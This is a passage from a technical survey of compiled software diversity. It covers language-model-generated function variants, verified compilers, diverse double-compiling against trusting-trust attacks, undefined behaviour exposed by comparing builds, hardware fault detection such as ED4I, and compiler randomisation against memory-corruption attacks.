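Some projects have only one suitable compiler. *Galápagos* describes a tool of the same name that keeps the compiler and varies the source code. Its language model rewrites an existing function rather than working from a specification, so the results are variants rather than versions. Three of the tool's developers later repeated the Launch Interceptor experiment with coding agents, which did work from a specification.

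The tool prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to write ten versions of a C function in C and ten in Go. It discards any that do not compile or that fail the project's tests. An equivalence checker, alive-tv, then tries to prove that each remaining version gives the same result as the original for every input. For one function in a cryptography library, the checker found that a version that passed all the tests gave a different result from the original for the inputs 131,074 and 51,111,936. The tool then builds a function that runs the original and all the versions proved equivalent, compares their results, and stops the program if any differ.

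Ron and colleagues applied it to 30 functions from six widely used cryptography and multimedia projects. The detailed results list 170 proved rewrites out of 600, although the paper's summary gives 234. Optimisation removed some of the diversity by turning different source code into identical instructions. At -O3, only 93 distinct pieces of machine code remained.

They then tested three known Clang miscompilations, each with a short function that triggers it. The tool combined the original function with rewrites proved equivalent to it, ten for each of two bugs and two for the third. In all three cases Clang miscompiled only the original, and the program stopped instead of returning a wrong result. A majority vote would have returned the correct result.

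Three bugs are a small sample, and the test was favourable to rewriting, because a function cut down to the few lines needed to trigger a bug may stop triggering it after almost any change. Compiler testers have had less success comparing equivalent programs built with a single compiler. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, this method exposed 16 bugs, while comparing compilers exposed 34. In *RVISmith* it exposed 4 of 13 new bugs, all of them crashes rather than wrong results. The testers changed the programs less than a language model would, only deleting code that never ran or moving instructions that load and store data. Still, the results suggest that rewriting the source protects less well than using a second compiler.

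The method has other limits. It works only for functions whose sole effect is to return a result, and the functions tested did not call other functions. Running two variants one after the other takes about twice as long as running one. The checker compares the programs after the front end has translated them, so if the front end mistranslates the original and the rewrites in the same way, the proof will still succeed.

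### A compiler proved correct

A project can also try to prevent miscompilation altogether by using a compiler such as CompCert, whose main translation steps have been proved correct. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no optimiser bugs, although they found them in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could not find a miscompilation.

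The bugs they had found in earlier releases of CompCert were all outside the proof. Six were in the front end, which nobody had verified. One of these made CompCert treat −1 as greater than 0 or 1 in a comparison. The lead developer responded by extending the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types. In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the processor omitted this limit because its author had assumed that the assembler, the program that turns instructions into their numeric form, would reject such a number. The assembler did reject them, so neither mistake could lead to a wrong executable.

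The proof therefore depends on how accurately people have described the C language and the processor. It does not cover the assembler, linker or libraries. The front-end bugs show that the unproved parts of a verified compiler can contain ordinary mistakes, which a second compiler might expose.

Within its limits, a proof rules out miscompilation for every input, whereas running two variants reveals a miscompilation only when an input triggers it. But a proof does not protect against hardware faults. A designer who also wants that protection can compile one variant with CompCert and the other with an ordinary compiler, provided that CompCert supports the processor and the parts of C that the program uses.

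### Detecting a subverted compiler

A miscompilation can also be deliberate. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler executable with two hidden additions. The first inserted a secret password into the login program when the compiler compiled it. The second inserted both additions into the new executable when the compiler compiled its own source code. The source code of both programs was clean, so nobody could find the attack by reading it, and recompiling the compiler with itself did not remove the attack.

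David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, shows how a second compiler can reveal such an attack. Suppose that a developer has the source code of compiler A and a suspect executable of it, and also has an unrelated compiler T. In the simplest case, where A compiles itself, the steps are:

1. Compile A's source code with the suspect executable, and check that the result is identical to the suspect executable. If it is not, the developer does not know exactly how the executable was made.
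2. Compile A's source code with T. This gives a new executable of A, whose machine code will differ from the suspect one because T translates differently.
3. Compile A's source code again, this time with the new executable.
4. Compare the result of step 3 with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

The executable from step 2 and an untampered executable of A are two translations of the same program. They contain different instructions, but they must give the same output for the same input. Here the input is A's source code and the output is an executable, so the results of steps 1 and 3 should match exactly. If the suspect executable contains Thompson's additions, the result of step 1 will contain them too, but the result of step 3 will not, because neither T nor A's source code adds them.

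This reasoning depends on several assumptions:

- T translates A's source code correctly and does not contain the same attack. It may have other faults, or even a different attack, as long as these do not affect this compilation.
- A's source code avoids undefined behaviour that could affect the result, and uses only language features that T supports.
- A always produces the same output from the same input. If it inserts the date, or makes random choices without a fixed seed, honest executables will not match.
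- The developer has the exact source code, settings and libraries that produced the suspect executable.
- The computer and the programs that carry out the steps and the comparison are themselves trustworthy.

Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate attack.

A mismatch can result from an unmet assumption or an accidental miscompilation by T, so it does not prove an attack. A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code, so anyone can learn what the compiler does by reading that source. But the source code can still be wrong. For example, if A's optimiser contains a wrong safety check, both executables will contain it and the comparison will succeed.

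## Source-code faults: which ones compiled variants reveal

Variants compiled from a faulty source program all contain the fault, but only some faults make them give different answers.

### Two faulty functions

Both C functions below process readings from three temperature sensors. The first should return their average, but the programmer divided by 2 instead of 3.

```
int average(int a, int b, int c) {
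    return (a + b + c) / 2;
}
```

For readings of 20, 21 and 22 degrees, the code computes 63 / 2, which C's integer division truncates to 31. A compiler can choose any registers and add the readings in any order, but if it is correct, the compiled program must return 31. Three variants would all return 31, and a voter would accept it.

The second function should return the highest reading, but the programmer forgot to give `max` a starting value.

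```
int highest(int a, int b, int c) {
    int max;
    if (a > max) max = a;
    if (b > max) max = b;
    if (c > max) max = c;
    return max;
}
```

Reading an unset variable is undefined behaviour. In practice, `max` often starts with whatever value the program last left in its register or memory location, and this value can differ between variants.

| Readings | Leftover number in A and B | A returns | B returns | Result |
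|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 21, 22 | 0 and −7 | 22 | 22 | Both are right, and the fault stays hidden |
| 20, 21, 22 | 0 and 5,000 | 22 | 5,000 | The variants disagree |
| −5, −3, −8 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | Both are wrong, and they agree |

### What the language leaves open

The difference between the two functions follows from what a correct compiler must preserve. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of results that the language permits for input *x*. Every correct variant must give a result in *R*(*x*). If the set contains only one result, all correct variants give that result, even if the programmer wanted a different one. If it contains several, for example because the compiler may evaluate arguments in either order, the variants may differ. If the program performs an undefined operation, the set contains every possible result.

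Correct variants can therefore expose a source fault only where the result depends on something the language doesn't fully specify. Wrong formulas, misread requirements and forgotten cases usually give a single defined result, so the variants all fail in the same way and voting can't remove the failure. The Ariane 501 overflow was this kind of fault if Ada's checks were on, because Ada defines the exception that an overflow raises.

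The variants may agree even when the language leaves an operation's result open. The system detects a disagreement only if an input triggers the operation, the variants handle it differently, and the difference reaches an output that the system compares.

### Faults that depend on memory layout

The same source-code fault can have different effects in two compiled variants because they arrange memory differently. Suppose a furnace program stores three readings in an array and its shut-off temperature, 800 degrees, in a separate variable. A loop that runs once too often writes a fourth reading past the end of the array. In variant A, the shut-off temperature comes directly after the array, so the fourth reading, 21, replaces 800 and the furnace shuts down when it is barely warm. In variant B, the compiler left a gap after the array, so the furnace works normally.

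Engineers were already using diverse compiling against hardware faults and compiler defects. In *Evaluation of Diverse Compiling for Software-Fault Detection*, Höller, Kajtazovic and colleagues (2015) used different compilers and compiler settings to vary the memory layout, and measured how often this exposed memory-related faults in the source code, such as missing initialisation, while the program was running. Diverse compiling helped to detect up to about 70 per cent of these faults. That figure is a maximum, so a designer who picks two compilers may get a much lower rate.

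The figure also covers only memory-related faults, whose share of all faults depends on the program and how well its developers have tested it. The Karlsruhe experiment gives a rough upper limit for one case. Of the 18 faults left after acceptance testing, only 8 did not come from the specification. Even if all 8 had been memory-related, a 70 per cent detection rate would have exposed only five or six of the 18.

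### Ten variants of 18,142 faulty programs

*Finding Unstable Code via Compiler-Driven Differential Testing* (Li and Su, 2023) gives detection rates for several kinds of fault. Its method, CompDiff, compiles a program with GCC and Clang at five optimisation levels each, runs the ten variants on the same input and reports any difference in output. Li and Su tested it on 18,142 small programs, each with a known fault, from the Juliet suite published by the US standards agency NIST.

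They compared the results with those of three sanitizers, which are compiler options that insert checks around risky operations and report a fault when a check fails. The table leaves out four small groups with 134 programs in total.

| Kind of fault | Programs | Found by comparing variants | Found by sanitizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array | 12,787 | 63% | 94% |
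| Integer overflow and underflow | 2,929 | 11% | 33% |
| Uninitialised memory | 1,026 | 92% | 7% |
| Various other undefined behaviour | 523 | 92% | 36% |
| Division by zero | 437 | 29% | 54% |
| Use of a null pointer, which points to no object | 306 | 93% | 92% |

The first and third rows together give a detection rate of about 65 per cent for memory-related faults, close to the best result of Höller's group. The rate for the whole collection is about 57 per cent, but this is not an estimate for ordinary software, because Li and Su chose only programs whose faults involve undefined behaviour.

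The sanitizers did badly on uninitialised memory because the one that checks for it reports a fault only when an unset value determines which branch the program takes. If the program just prints the value, the sanitizer reports nothing, but the variants may print different numbers.

Comparing variants worked worst for integer overflow. On common processors, a sum that is too large wraps around to a negative number, so the variants often get the same wrong result. They can differ when a compiler rearranges the calculation. For example, Li and Su describe code that multiplies two 32-bit integers and adds the product to a 64-bit one. If both factors are 100,000, a variant that multiplies in 32 bits gets a product of 1,410,065,408. Clang at -O1 converted the factors to 64 bits first, which gives the correct product of 10,000,000,000.

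Using more than two variants helped surprisingly little. The best pair, GCC at -O0 and Clang at -O3, found about 98 per cent of the faults that all ten variants found together. An eleventh variant would probably not have found most of the faults that the ten missed. Either every variant handled them the same way, or the error never reached the output. The worst pair was GCC at -O2 and -O3, which is also weak against miscompilation.

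### Faults found in real programs

Li and Su then applied the method to 23 open-source projects of 10,000 to 4.6 million lines of code. They got the test inputs from a fuzzer, a tool that keeps altering inputs and saves those that reach new parts of the program. They repeated each 24-hour run ten times per project.

The comparisons exposed 78 previously unknown bugs. Developers confirmed 65 of them and had fixed 52 by the time of publication.

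| Cause of the disagreement | Bugs | Also found by sanitizers |
|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised memory | 27 | 21 |
| Memory errors | 13 | 13 |
| Integer errors | 8 | 8 |
| Order of evaluation | 2 | 0 |
| Comparing pointers to unrelated objects | 1 | 0 |
| Line numbers that compilers may report differently | 6 | 0 |
| Other causes | 21 | 0 |

About half of the bugs involved memory, but the share among all bugs may differ because the method could not detect wrong formulas. The other causes included three miscompilations, two by GCC and one by Clang, all in a JavaScript interpreter called MuJS. In another case, a program printed a memory address instead of the value stored there.

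Sanitizers missed 36 of the 78 bugs. But they found many bugs that the comparison missed in the same projects, so neither method can replace the other.

Oh and Kim (2026), in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, used a related method to look for safety checks that optimisation removes or corrupts. They took 34 programs containing such checks, randomly altered LLVM's internal form of them to make 340 variants, and compared builds at -O0 and -O2. They discarded 110 variants as invalid and fuzzed each of the rest for an hour. In 23 cases the optimised build silently behaved differently. Nineteen of these appeared on a single run, and the other four appeared only when the fuzzer found a suitable input. Some of the alterations inserted undefined values, so the 23 cases are weak evidence of how often programmers write such code.

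### When compilers exploit a fault in the same way

Two compilers can exploit the same undefined behaviour, so their variants produce the same wrong answer. The function below is meant to add 100 to a number, or return −1 if the sum is too large for a 32-bit integer.

```
int add_margin(int x) {
    if (x + 100 < x) return -1;
    return x + 100;
}
```

The programmer expected an overflowing sum to wrap around to a negative number, which the check would catch. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so a compiler may assume it never happens. Under that assumption, *x* + 100 is never less than *x*, so the compiler can delete the check. Oh and Kim give nearly the same check as an example of what GCC and LLVM remove.

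If *x* is 2,147,483,600, three variants could behave like this:

| Variant | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCC at -O2 | Deleted | −2,147,483,596 |
| Clang at -O2 | Deleted | −2,147,483,596 |
| Clang at -O0 | Kept | −1 |

A system with only the first two variants would not detect the fault. With all three, a majority vote would overrule the only variant that did what the programmer intended.

In *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (2016), Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues tested 12 C and C++ compilers on six checks of this sort, based on code from real systems. Many compilers deleted at least one check, some even with optimisation switched off. The results for GCC 4.9.1 and Clang 3.4, both from 2014, show that two compilers can treat one check the same way and another differently. In the table, *p* is a pointer and *x* is a signed integer.

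| Check | GCC | Clang | Can a GCC variant and a Clang variant disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p + 100 < p` | Deletes it | Deletes it | Not because of this check |
| `x + 100 < x` | Deletes it | Deletes it | Not because of this check |
| `!p`, after the program has already used *p* | Deletes it | Keeps it | Yes |
| `!(1 << x)` | Keeps it | Deletes it | Yes |
| `abs(x) < 0` | Deletes it | Keeps it | Yes |

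The pattern changes as compilers develop. Clang 1.0, from 2009, deleted only one of these five checks, while Clang 3.4 deleted three. Two variants that once disagreed about a fault may therefore agree after a compiler upgrade, even if the source code is unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe bitter arguments in which programmers complain that the deletions make no sense, and compiler developers reply that the language permits them and that the source code is broken.

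Different compilers delete the same overflow check much more often than they share a miscompilation, because their developers follow the same standard and design them to remove such checks so that programs run faster.

Wang and colleagues' tool, Stack, finds deleted checks without running the program. It optimises the code once as if overflow wrapped around and null pointers were usable, then again under the real rules of C. If code disappears only the second time, the programmer probably misunderstood the language. Because Stack needs only one optimiser, it can find a check that every compiler deletes. It found 161 bugs that were confirmed and corrected. The same group estimated that 40 per cent of the 8,575 C and C++ packages in one release of Debian Linux contained such code.

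### Which answer is right

When variants disagree because of undefined behaviour, the source language does not guarantee that any of them is right. Li and Su found a case in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, where both variants were wrong. The program is meant to print "who-is A tell B". It calls one function twice to convert the two addresses to text, but the function stores its result in the same place each time, so the second call overwrites the first result. Clang makes the calls from left to right, so its variant prints "who-is B tell B". GCC makes them from right to left, so its variant prints "who-is A tell A". With two GCC variants and one Clang variant, a voter would choose "who-is A tell A".

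The processor can also decide the vote. In C, shifting a 32-bit number by 32 or more places is undefined. Wang and colleagues list what three processor families return when a program shifts the number 1 to the left:

| Places shifted | ARM | PowerPC | x86 (Intel-compatible) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A programmer would probably expect 0 both times, since the single 1 has moved out of the number. The vote gives 0 for a shift of 32 places but not for 64. Using different processors exposes the fault, but the majority answer depends on how each manufacturer built its shift instruction.

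A system that can stop safely should therefore stop when its variants disagree in this way, instead of taking a vote. If it has to keep running, voting may still help when the fault damages only one variant, as with the overwritten shut-off temperature.

### Disagreements that are not faults

Some programs give different results because the language permits more than one. The C standard allows compilers to number the lines of a statement differently, so two builds of the PHP interpreter reported the same error on different lines. Clang at -O3 sometimes replaces a call to the general power function with a faster one for powers of two, which changes the last digits of the result. Such differences caused brotli, a compression program, to produce different compressed files.

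Li and Su count all such cases as bugs because users of different builds get different results. In a system that runs variants side by side, they are false alarms if each result is acceptable. At least ten of the 78 disagreements, the six about line numbers and four about floating-point arithmetic, would have stopped such a system needlessly.

Fixed compiler settings can remove many floating-point differences, but the differences are harder to remove when the variants run on different kinds of hardware. *LLM4FP* (2025) describes tests in which a language model wrote programs intended to provoke such differences. The differences appeared mainly between Nvidia's compiler for graphics processors and the ordinary compilers GCC and Clang, rather than between those two.

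Times, random numbers and memory addresses in the output also differ from run to run. Li and Su used a script to delete the time of day from one program's warnings before comparing them. Their method raised no false alarms on corrected versions of the Juliet programs, but they had already excluded programs whose output is meant to vary. A designer who wants to run variants in service has to filter out such differences too, and should compare only the outputs that matter, such as the position of a valve.

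### Finding faults in testing or in service

Most faults that variants can expose are easier to find and fix before the program goes into service. A tester can run ten variants and several sanitizers on millions of inputs, including ones that rarely occur in use. Correcting the source code then removes the fault from every variant.

A running system usually has only two or three variants, and speed limits which ones it can use. Both pairs that Li and Su recommend include an unoptimised build, which is slow, and a system that waits for both results runs no faster than the slower variant. Clang at -O0 and GCC at -Os, a setting that favours small programs, together found 69 of the 78 real bugs.

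When a project tests its program with the same variants it plans to run, some faults will remain because no test input triggered them, and the running variants may still catch these. Others will remain because the variants handled them identically, and those will usually stay hidden in service too. Faults involving uninitialised memory are a partial exception, because the value left in a memory location depends on what the program did earlier, and a system that has run for months may reach states that no short test produced.

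Testing can't show that no such faults remain. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved the verified compiler CompCert to another proof language. It used sanitizers to screen its test programs for undefined behaviour, but warns that a program with no sanitizer report may still contain some.

A project can also remove the undefined behaviour by changing how it compiles the program. GCC has an option that stops a program when a signed integer overflows, and Clang has one that also covers several other operations. Compilers can also initialise every variable to zero. If all variants are compiled this way, `highest` returns the right answer when at least one reading is above zero, but wrongly returns 0 when every reading is negative. This makes the program safer, but the variants then agree on every input, so comparing them cannot reveal the remaining fault.

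### What memory-safe languages leave

Languages such as Java and Rust do this more thoroughly by making most of these faults impossible or giving them a defined result. The Java and Rust compilers reject `highest` because it reads `max` before setting it. When a Java program reads past the end of an array, the language requires an exception, so all its variants raise the same exception at the same point. The exception already reveals the fault, so comparing variants would add nothing. The system still needs a safe way to handle the exception, since all the variants stop normal work together.

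Compiled variants can still disagree in some cases. Rust lets programmers mark parts of a program as unsafe, where the compiler no longer rules out memory errors, and programs in both languages can call libraries written in C. By default, when an integer overflows in Rust, a debug build stops the program and an optimised build wraps the number around, so comparing the two would expose the overflow. Programs with several threads may also give results that depend on which thread runs first, and the timing can differ between variants.

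None of this helps with a wrong formula such as the one in `average`, which gives the same wrong answer in Java, Rust and C. For a program written entirely in the safe part of such a language, compiled variants are mainly useful against faults in the compiler and the hardware.

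## Hardware faults: what compiled variants detect

A correctly written and compiled program can still give a wrong result on a damaged processor. The usual protection is a second processor, but many products have only one. These products can run the program twice and compare the results, but this detects only some hardware faults.

### Running the same executable twice

The C function below adds up the energy a heater uses, given its power and running time.

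```
int energy(int power, int minutes) {
    int total = 0;
    while (minutes > 0) {
        total = total + power;
        minutes = minutes - 1;
    }
    return total;
}
```

With a power of 9 and a time of 3 minutes, the function should return 27, which is 0001 1011 in eight bits. Suppose the executable keeps `total` in register r2, which is also where the calling code reads the result.

A transient fault is a temporary disturbance, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic-ray particle. If the fault clears the bit worth 8 at the end of the first run, the function returns 19. The second run returns 27, so comparing the results reveals the fault, and a third run can show which is right.

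A permanent fault, such as a manufacturing defect, is still there during the second run. Suppose the bit worth 8 in r2 is stuck at 0. The first addition gives 9, but r2 stores 1. The next two additions give 10 and 11, which r2 stores as 2 and 3. The function returns 3 on both runs of the same executable.

### What a compiled variant changes

A variant from another compiler might keep the running total in r5 and copy it to r2 at the end. The total then reaches 27 and loses its 8 only in the copy, so this variant returns 19. A third variant might replace the loop with one multiplication and would also return 19. Either result differs from the original's, which exposes the fault. But the two results match each other, because every variant has to leave its result in r2 for the calling code.

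In the Vienna thesis *Automatisierte Softwarediversität zur Erkennung von Hardwarefehlern*, Gaiswinkler (2009) tested whether compiled variants of a program can reveal hardware faults, using an emulator that could simulate broken registers. Different compilers and optimisation levels produced five variants of each of two test programs. Comparing the variants revealed every injected fault. The test covered only two programs and one kind of fault, so it is weak evidence about other software, and Gaiswinkler called for tests with more programs.

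Höller's group at Graz University of Technology got lower detection rates. They ran fault-injection tests for the ARM9, a processor used in embedded devices, with three benchmark programs. Diverse compiling detected about 90 per cent of the register faults and about 70 per cent of the faults in the instruction decoder, the circuit that works out which operation an instruction calls for. The difference is plausible because a compiler can usually choose another register, but nearly every program needs to load, add and jump.

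### ED4I: the same program with different numbers

Changing the data can expose a fault even when both runs use the same registers and instructions. *ED4I* (Oh, Mitra and McCluskey, 2002), short for "error detection by diverse data and duplicated instructions", describes a method in which a second program works with every number multiplied by a constant *k*. The system then checks whether the second program's result is *k* times the first's.

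The second program needs different rules for some operations. If *x*′ = *kx* and *y*′ = *ky*, the rules for *k* = −2 are:

| Original program | Transformed program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constant *c* | −2*c* | Constants need scaling too |
| *x* + *y* | *x*′ + *y*′ | The sum is already *k*(*x* + *y*) |
| *x* × *y* | (*x*′ × *y*′) / −2 | The product contains *k* twice |
| *x* / *y* | (*x*′ / *y*′) × −2 | The two factors of *k* cancel |
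| *x* < *y* | *x*′ > *y*′ | A negative *k* reverses the order |

For the heater, this gives:

```
int energy_k(int power, int minutes) {
    int total = 0;
    while (minutes < 0) {
        total = total + power;
        minutes = minutes + 2;
    }
    return total;
}
```

The inputs are now −18 and −6, and the result should be −54. The next table shows both programs running on the processor whose r2 has the bit worth 8 stuck at 0. Negative numbers are in two's complement, so −18 is 1110 1110.

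| Addition | Original: calculated | Original: stored | Transformed: calculated | Transformed: stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 (0000 1001) | 1 (0000 0001) | −18 (1110 1110) | −26 (1110 0110) |
| Second | 10 (0000 1010) | 2 (0000 0010) | −44 (1101 0100) | −44 |
| Third | 11 (0000 1011) | 3 (0000 0011) | −62 (1100 0010) | −62 |

The original program returns 3, so the transformed program should return −6. It returns −62 instead, so the system detects the fault. The system cannot recover the right answer, because both results are wrong.

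When a stuck bit affects only the final results, detection is certain. The bit changes each stored result either by the same amount *e* or not at all. To hide an error of *e* in the first result, the second would have to change by −2*e*, which this bit cannot do. In a longer calculation, errors can build up or cancel, so they are detected only with some probability.

ED4I can miss a fault in the instruction decoder. Suppose the processor adds whenever it should subtract. The original program calculates *x* + *y* instead of *x* − *y*, and the transformed one calculates *kx* + *ky*. The second result is *k* times the first, so the check passes. A transformed program that uses different instructions may reveal the fault, as when `energy_k` adds 2 where the original subtracts 1. Compiling the two programs differently would make them more likely to use different instructions.

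### Overflow and the choice of *k*

Multiplying every number by −2 requires one more bit. An eight-bit number can range from −128 to 127, so the original values have to stay between −63 and 64. If the heater's total were 100, the transformed total should be −200, but in eight bits it would typically wrap around to 56, and the system would report a hardware fault on a healthy processor.

Multiplication needs an even larger range. To multiply 5 by 7, the transformed program first calculates −10 × −14 = 140, which is too large for a signed eight-bit number, although the final result of −70 would fit. The developer can use a wider number format or prove that the values stay small. Dividing one factor by −2 before multiplying would also help, but the multiplier would then receive one of the original numbers, which reduces the diversity.

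A larger *k* reduces the usable range more without necessarily improving fault detection. Oh and colleagues judged each *k* by the probability of detecting a fault and by data integrity, the system's protection against undetected wrong results. In simulations of seven integer programs, −2 was the best choice for six because it gave the highest detection probability among the values with the best data integrity.

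Floating-point numbers need a constant other than −2. The format stores a sign, a fraction and an exponent, and multiplying by −2 leaves the fraction unchanged. If a broken circuit turned the fraction 1.5 into 1.0 in both programs, the results would be 1 and −2, and the check would pass. Oh and colleagues therefore choose one factor for the fraction and another for the exponent. Scaling the fraction can introduce rounding, so the comparison may need a tolerance.

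Rapita Systems' *Is it possible to use diversity on a single processor* describes a commercial tool that applies the transformation to embedded C programs. A customer has used it on several car applications, mainly to avoid maintaining a second program by hand. Arrays and pointers need special handling. The third element of an array, for example, does not move to position −6.

### Complementing the data

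In *Systematically Generated Diversity to Improve Online Hardware Fault Detection*, Dücker transforms each machine instruction to work on complemented data, which avoids almost all of the loss of range. For logical operations, the second program inverts every bit and replaces "or" with "and". A stuck bit in a register then corrupts exactly one of the two stored values, because they differ in every bit. For arithmetic, the second program uses negative numbers instead, because inverted bits make division very awkward. Switching between the two forms only requires adding or subtracting 1, and an algorithm can search for the fastest mixture.

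The transformed instructions may also set the processor's flags differently, so the program has to spend time correcting them before each conditional jump.

Dücker tested the method on a simulated Motorola 68000 with stuck bus lines, stuck register bits, and instructions that the processor executed as other instructions. At first, two separately designed algorithms left many hardware faults undetected, partly because both called the same library routines. Replacing these routines reduced the undetected wrong results, and transforming one of the two programs reduced them further. Dücker gives no detection rates, so the result cannot be compared with those from Graz or Vienna.

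### Recovering by changing the variant

Once a system has found a permanent fault, it may be able to keep using the damaged processor by running a variant that avoids the broken part. Höller, Rauter and colleagues (2015), in *Software-Based Fault Recovery via Adaptive Diversity for COTS Multi-Core Processors*, propose this for chips with several cores, three of which run the same task and vote:

1. The voter counts the errors of each core. If a core gives correct results again, the system treats the error as transient and resets the count.
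2. If the errors continue, the system changes how the program runs on that core, for example by widening the gaps between variables in memory.
3. If this fails, the core runs self-tests to locate the fault and sends the result to a remote server.
4. The server compiles new variants and simulates them with that fault on typical inputs. If one gives correct results often enough, the server sends it to the device.

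If r5 is broken, the server can use a GCC option that stops the compiler from using it. This would not help with r2 in the heater example, because the calling code reads the result from that register. Any library code that uses the broken register would also need to be recompiled.

Early tests of the second step ran a bit-counting program with simulated faults in the address decoder, which selects the memory cell for each address. Changing the gaps avoided 94 per cent of the faults that would otherwise have had an effect. These tests covered only one small program, and the complete procedure was still a proposal. Höller and colleagues point out that changing variants makes it harder to guarantee that a program meets its deadlines. In a shorter paper, *Adaptive Dynamic Software Diversity*, Höller, Rauter and colleagues extend the idea to software faults and attacks, reasoning that the system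 can change its variant without knowing what caused the errors.

### Real defects in data centres

Most of these tests simulated a bit that is always stuck or a circuit that always makes the same mistake. Subhasish Mitra, one of ED4I's inventors, has since studied real defects at Google. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about one in every 1,000 chips has manufacturing defects that can produce wrong results without warning. They call the stuck-bit model grossly inaccurate. They also argue that repeating the same instructions on a defective chip often reveals the defect, because the chip's internal state has changed in the meantime.

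The tool in *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) adds a second copy of many instructions to a program and compares the results. It detected errors on 100 of more than 3,000 servers that Google had withdrawn as suspect or defective. In a smaller group that the researchers studied closely, both copies were wrong but gave different results in 24 per cent of the detected cases.

Even a constant fault can have different effects. In a simulation, Vavelidou and colleagues fixed one control signal in a simple processor so that a number always appeared ready for use. The first of two identical multiplications ran before the number had arrived from memory, so it used 0 instead. The number had arrived by the time the second one ran, so its result was correct.

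Plain repetition is therefore more useful than the heater example suggests, at least on complex processors. But the servers had all passed factory tests, which catch defects more easily when they always produce the same error. A small microcontroller also has less internal state that could make two runs differ. And finding a defective server eventually is easier than catching every wrong result. A data centre can check only part of the time and replace a chip after a few errors, but a car's brake controller may have to detect the first error.

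A variant that uses different instructions would probably avoid only some of these faults. Of 93 servers for which the tool identified the failing instructions, 44 per cent had errors in more than one type, such as both arithmetic and memory instructions, so a variant that avoids one type would probably still fail on them. On another server, the only failing instruction was multiplication in the older 80-bit floating-point format, so a variant compiled to use newer instructions would probably have worked.

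Some defects appeared only when the two copies ran under deliberately different conditions. To expose the defect in one server, the tool had to force the processor to fetch a stored number from main memory instead of the cache. Programs with these memory checks ran about 42 times slower on average, which is acceptable in a test but rarely in service. Programs with repeated arithmetic ran 2.2 times slower.

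### Faults that the whole chip shares

Running copies on two cores of one chip protects against a defect in either core, but the cores usually share a power supply and clock. *SafeLS* (2023) explains that a disturbance in the power supply or clock can reach every redundant core, and that car safety standards require designers to prevent such common failures. The usual solution is lockstep, in which two cores run the same program and hardware compares their results. One core runs slightly behind the other, so a disturbance affects them at different points in the program and is likely to cause different errors.

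Lockstep occupies a core that could do other work. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) lists alternatives to lockstep for ordinary cores, including a hardware module that measures whether two cores' activity differs and a less efficient software module that needs no special hardware.

Different memory layouts can have a similar effect. An electromagnetic pulse can make a processor skip instructions, and two cores running identical code may skip the same ones. Baran (2026), in *Divergent Multi-Version Execution (DME)*, proposes inserting no-operation instructions at different places in each variant, so that jumps of equal length land on different instructions. Detection is not certain for every jump above a minimum length, although Baran claims it is. Suppose both variants have one no-operation instruction for every four useful ones, after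 the fourth in one variant and after the second in the other. A jump of five places from the first instruction then takes both variants to the fifth useful instruction, and they continue in agreement.

Variants also cannot correct a wrong value that both receive. If a faulty memory cell changes the heater's power from 9 to 1 before either program reads it, ED4I multiplies the wrong number by −2 and the results match. Error-correcting codes, which store extra bits with each number, protect against many such faults, but not against a sensor reading that was already wrong. A comparison that runs on the damaged processor can wrongly report a match. If the clock stops, neither program produces a result, and only a separate timer can detect the failure.

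A second chip with its own power supply and clock removes many of these common faults. If both chips are the same model, they still share any mistake in the processor's design. This is one reason to use different processors, as the Boeing 777 does in its flight computers.

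## Attacks: what compiled variants guarantee and what they only make less likely

A fault that affects one input in a billion may never cause a failure in normal use, but an attacker who finds that input can send it at any time. Average failure rates are therefore a poor measure of security, which depends on whether any input can defeat the system and how hard that input is to find.

The attacks that compiled variants can stop mostly exploit memory errors, such as the furnace program's overlong loop. An attacker chooses the input so that the value written past the end of the array helps the attack, for example by making the program jump to instructions it should not run at that point. The attacker usually needs to know exact addresses or distances in memory, and a compiler can change both.

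Giving each user a different variant makes an attack built for one copy likely to fail on another. Running several variants together under a monitor can rule out some attacks.

### What unique copies make harder

When everyone runs the same executable, an attacker can download a copy, perfect an attack on it in private and then use the attack on everyone else. Larsen and colleagues point out that attackers benefit from economies of scale, just as software companies do. If each copy is unique, attackers must repeat part of the work for each target. Like cryptography, this protection depends on a secret that has many possible values.

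Suppose a program has 65,536 equally likely layouts. An attack built for one of them would still work on about 15 in a million users. An attacker who kept guessing at one server that always restarted with the same layout would need about 33,000 attempts on average. Wrong guesses tend to crash the program, so the operators have a good chance of noticing the attack.

Operating systems already use a coarse form of this defence, called address space layout randomisation. Each time a program starts, the system places large areas of its memory at random addresses, so attackers can't learn a victim's addresses from their own copy of the program. But everyone has the same file on disk, so the distances within each area stay the same, and one leaked address can reveal the rest of that area. A randomising compiler changes those distances too.

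### How much survives diversification

Modern operating systems don't let programs execute data as code, so many attackers reuse gadgets, short pieces of code already in the program. In *ROP Gadget Prevalence and Survival Under Compiler-based Binary Diversification Schemes*, Coffman, Kelly and colleagues (2016) found that a few variants were enough to eliminate 90 to 99 per cent of gadgets, but that the rest might still suffice for an attack.

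Coffman and Gearhart (2019), in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, tested 100 variants of each of more than 100 small Unix programs. They picked random groups of 2 to 16 variants and counted the gadgets that did the same thing at the same address in every member. When the compiler shuffled the order of functions, 26 per cent of gadgets survived in pairs and about 8 per cent in the larger groups. With random instruction order, 9 per cent survived in pairs and 3 per cent in the larger groups.

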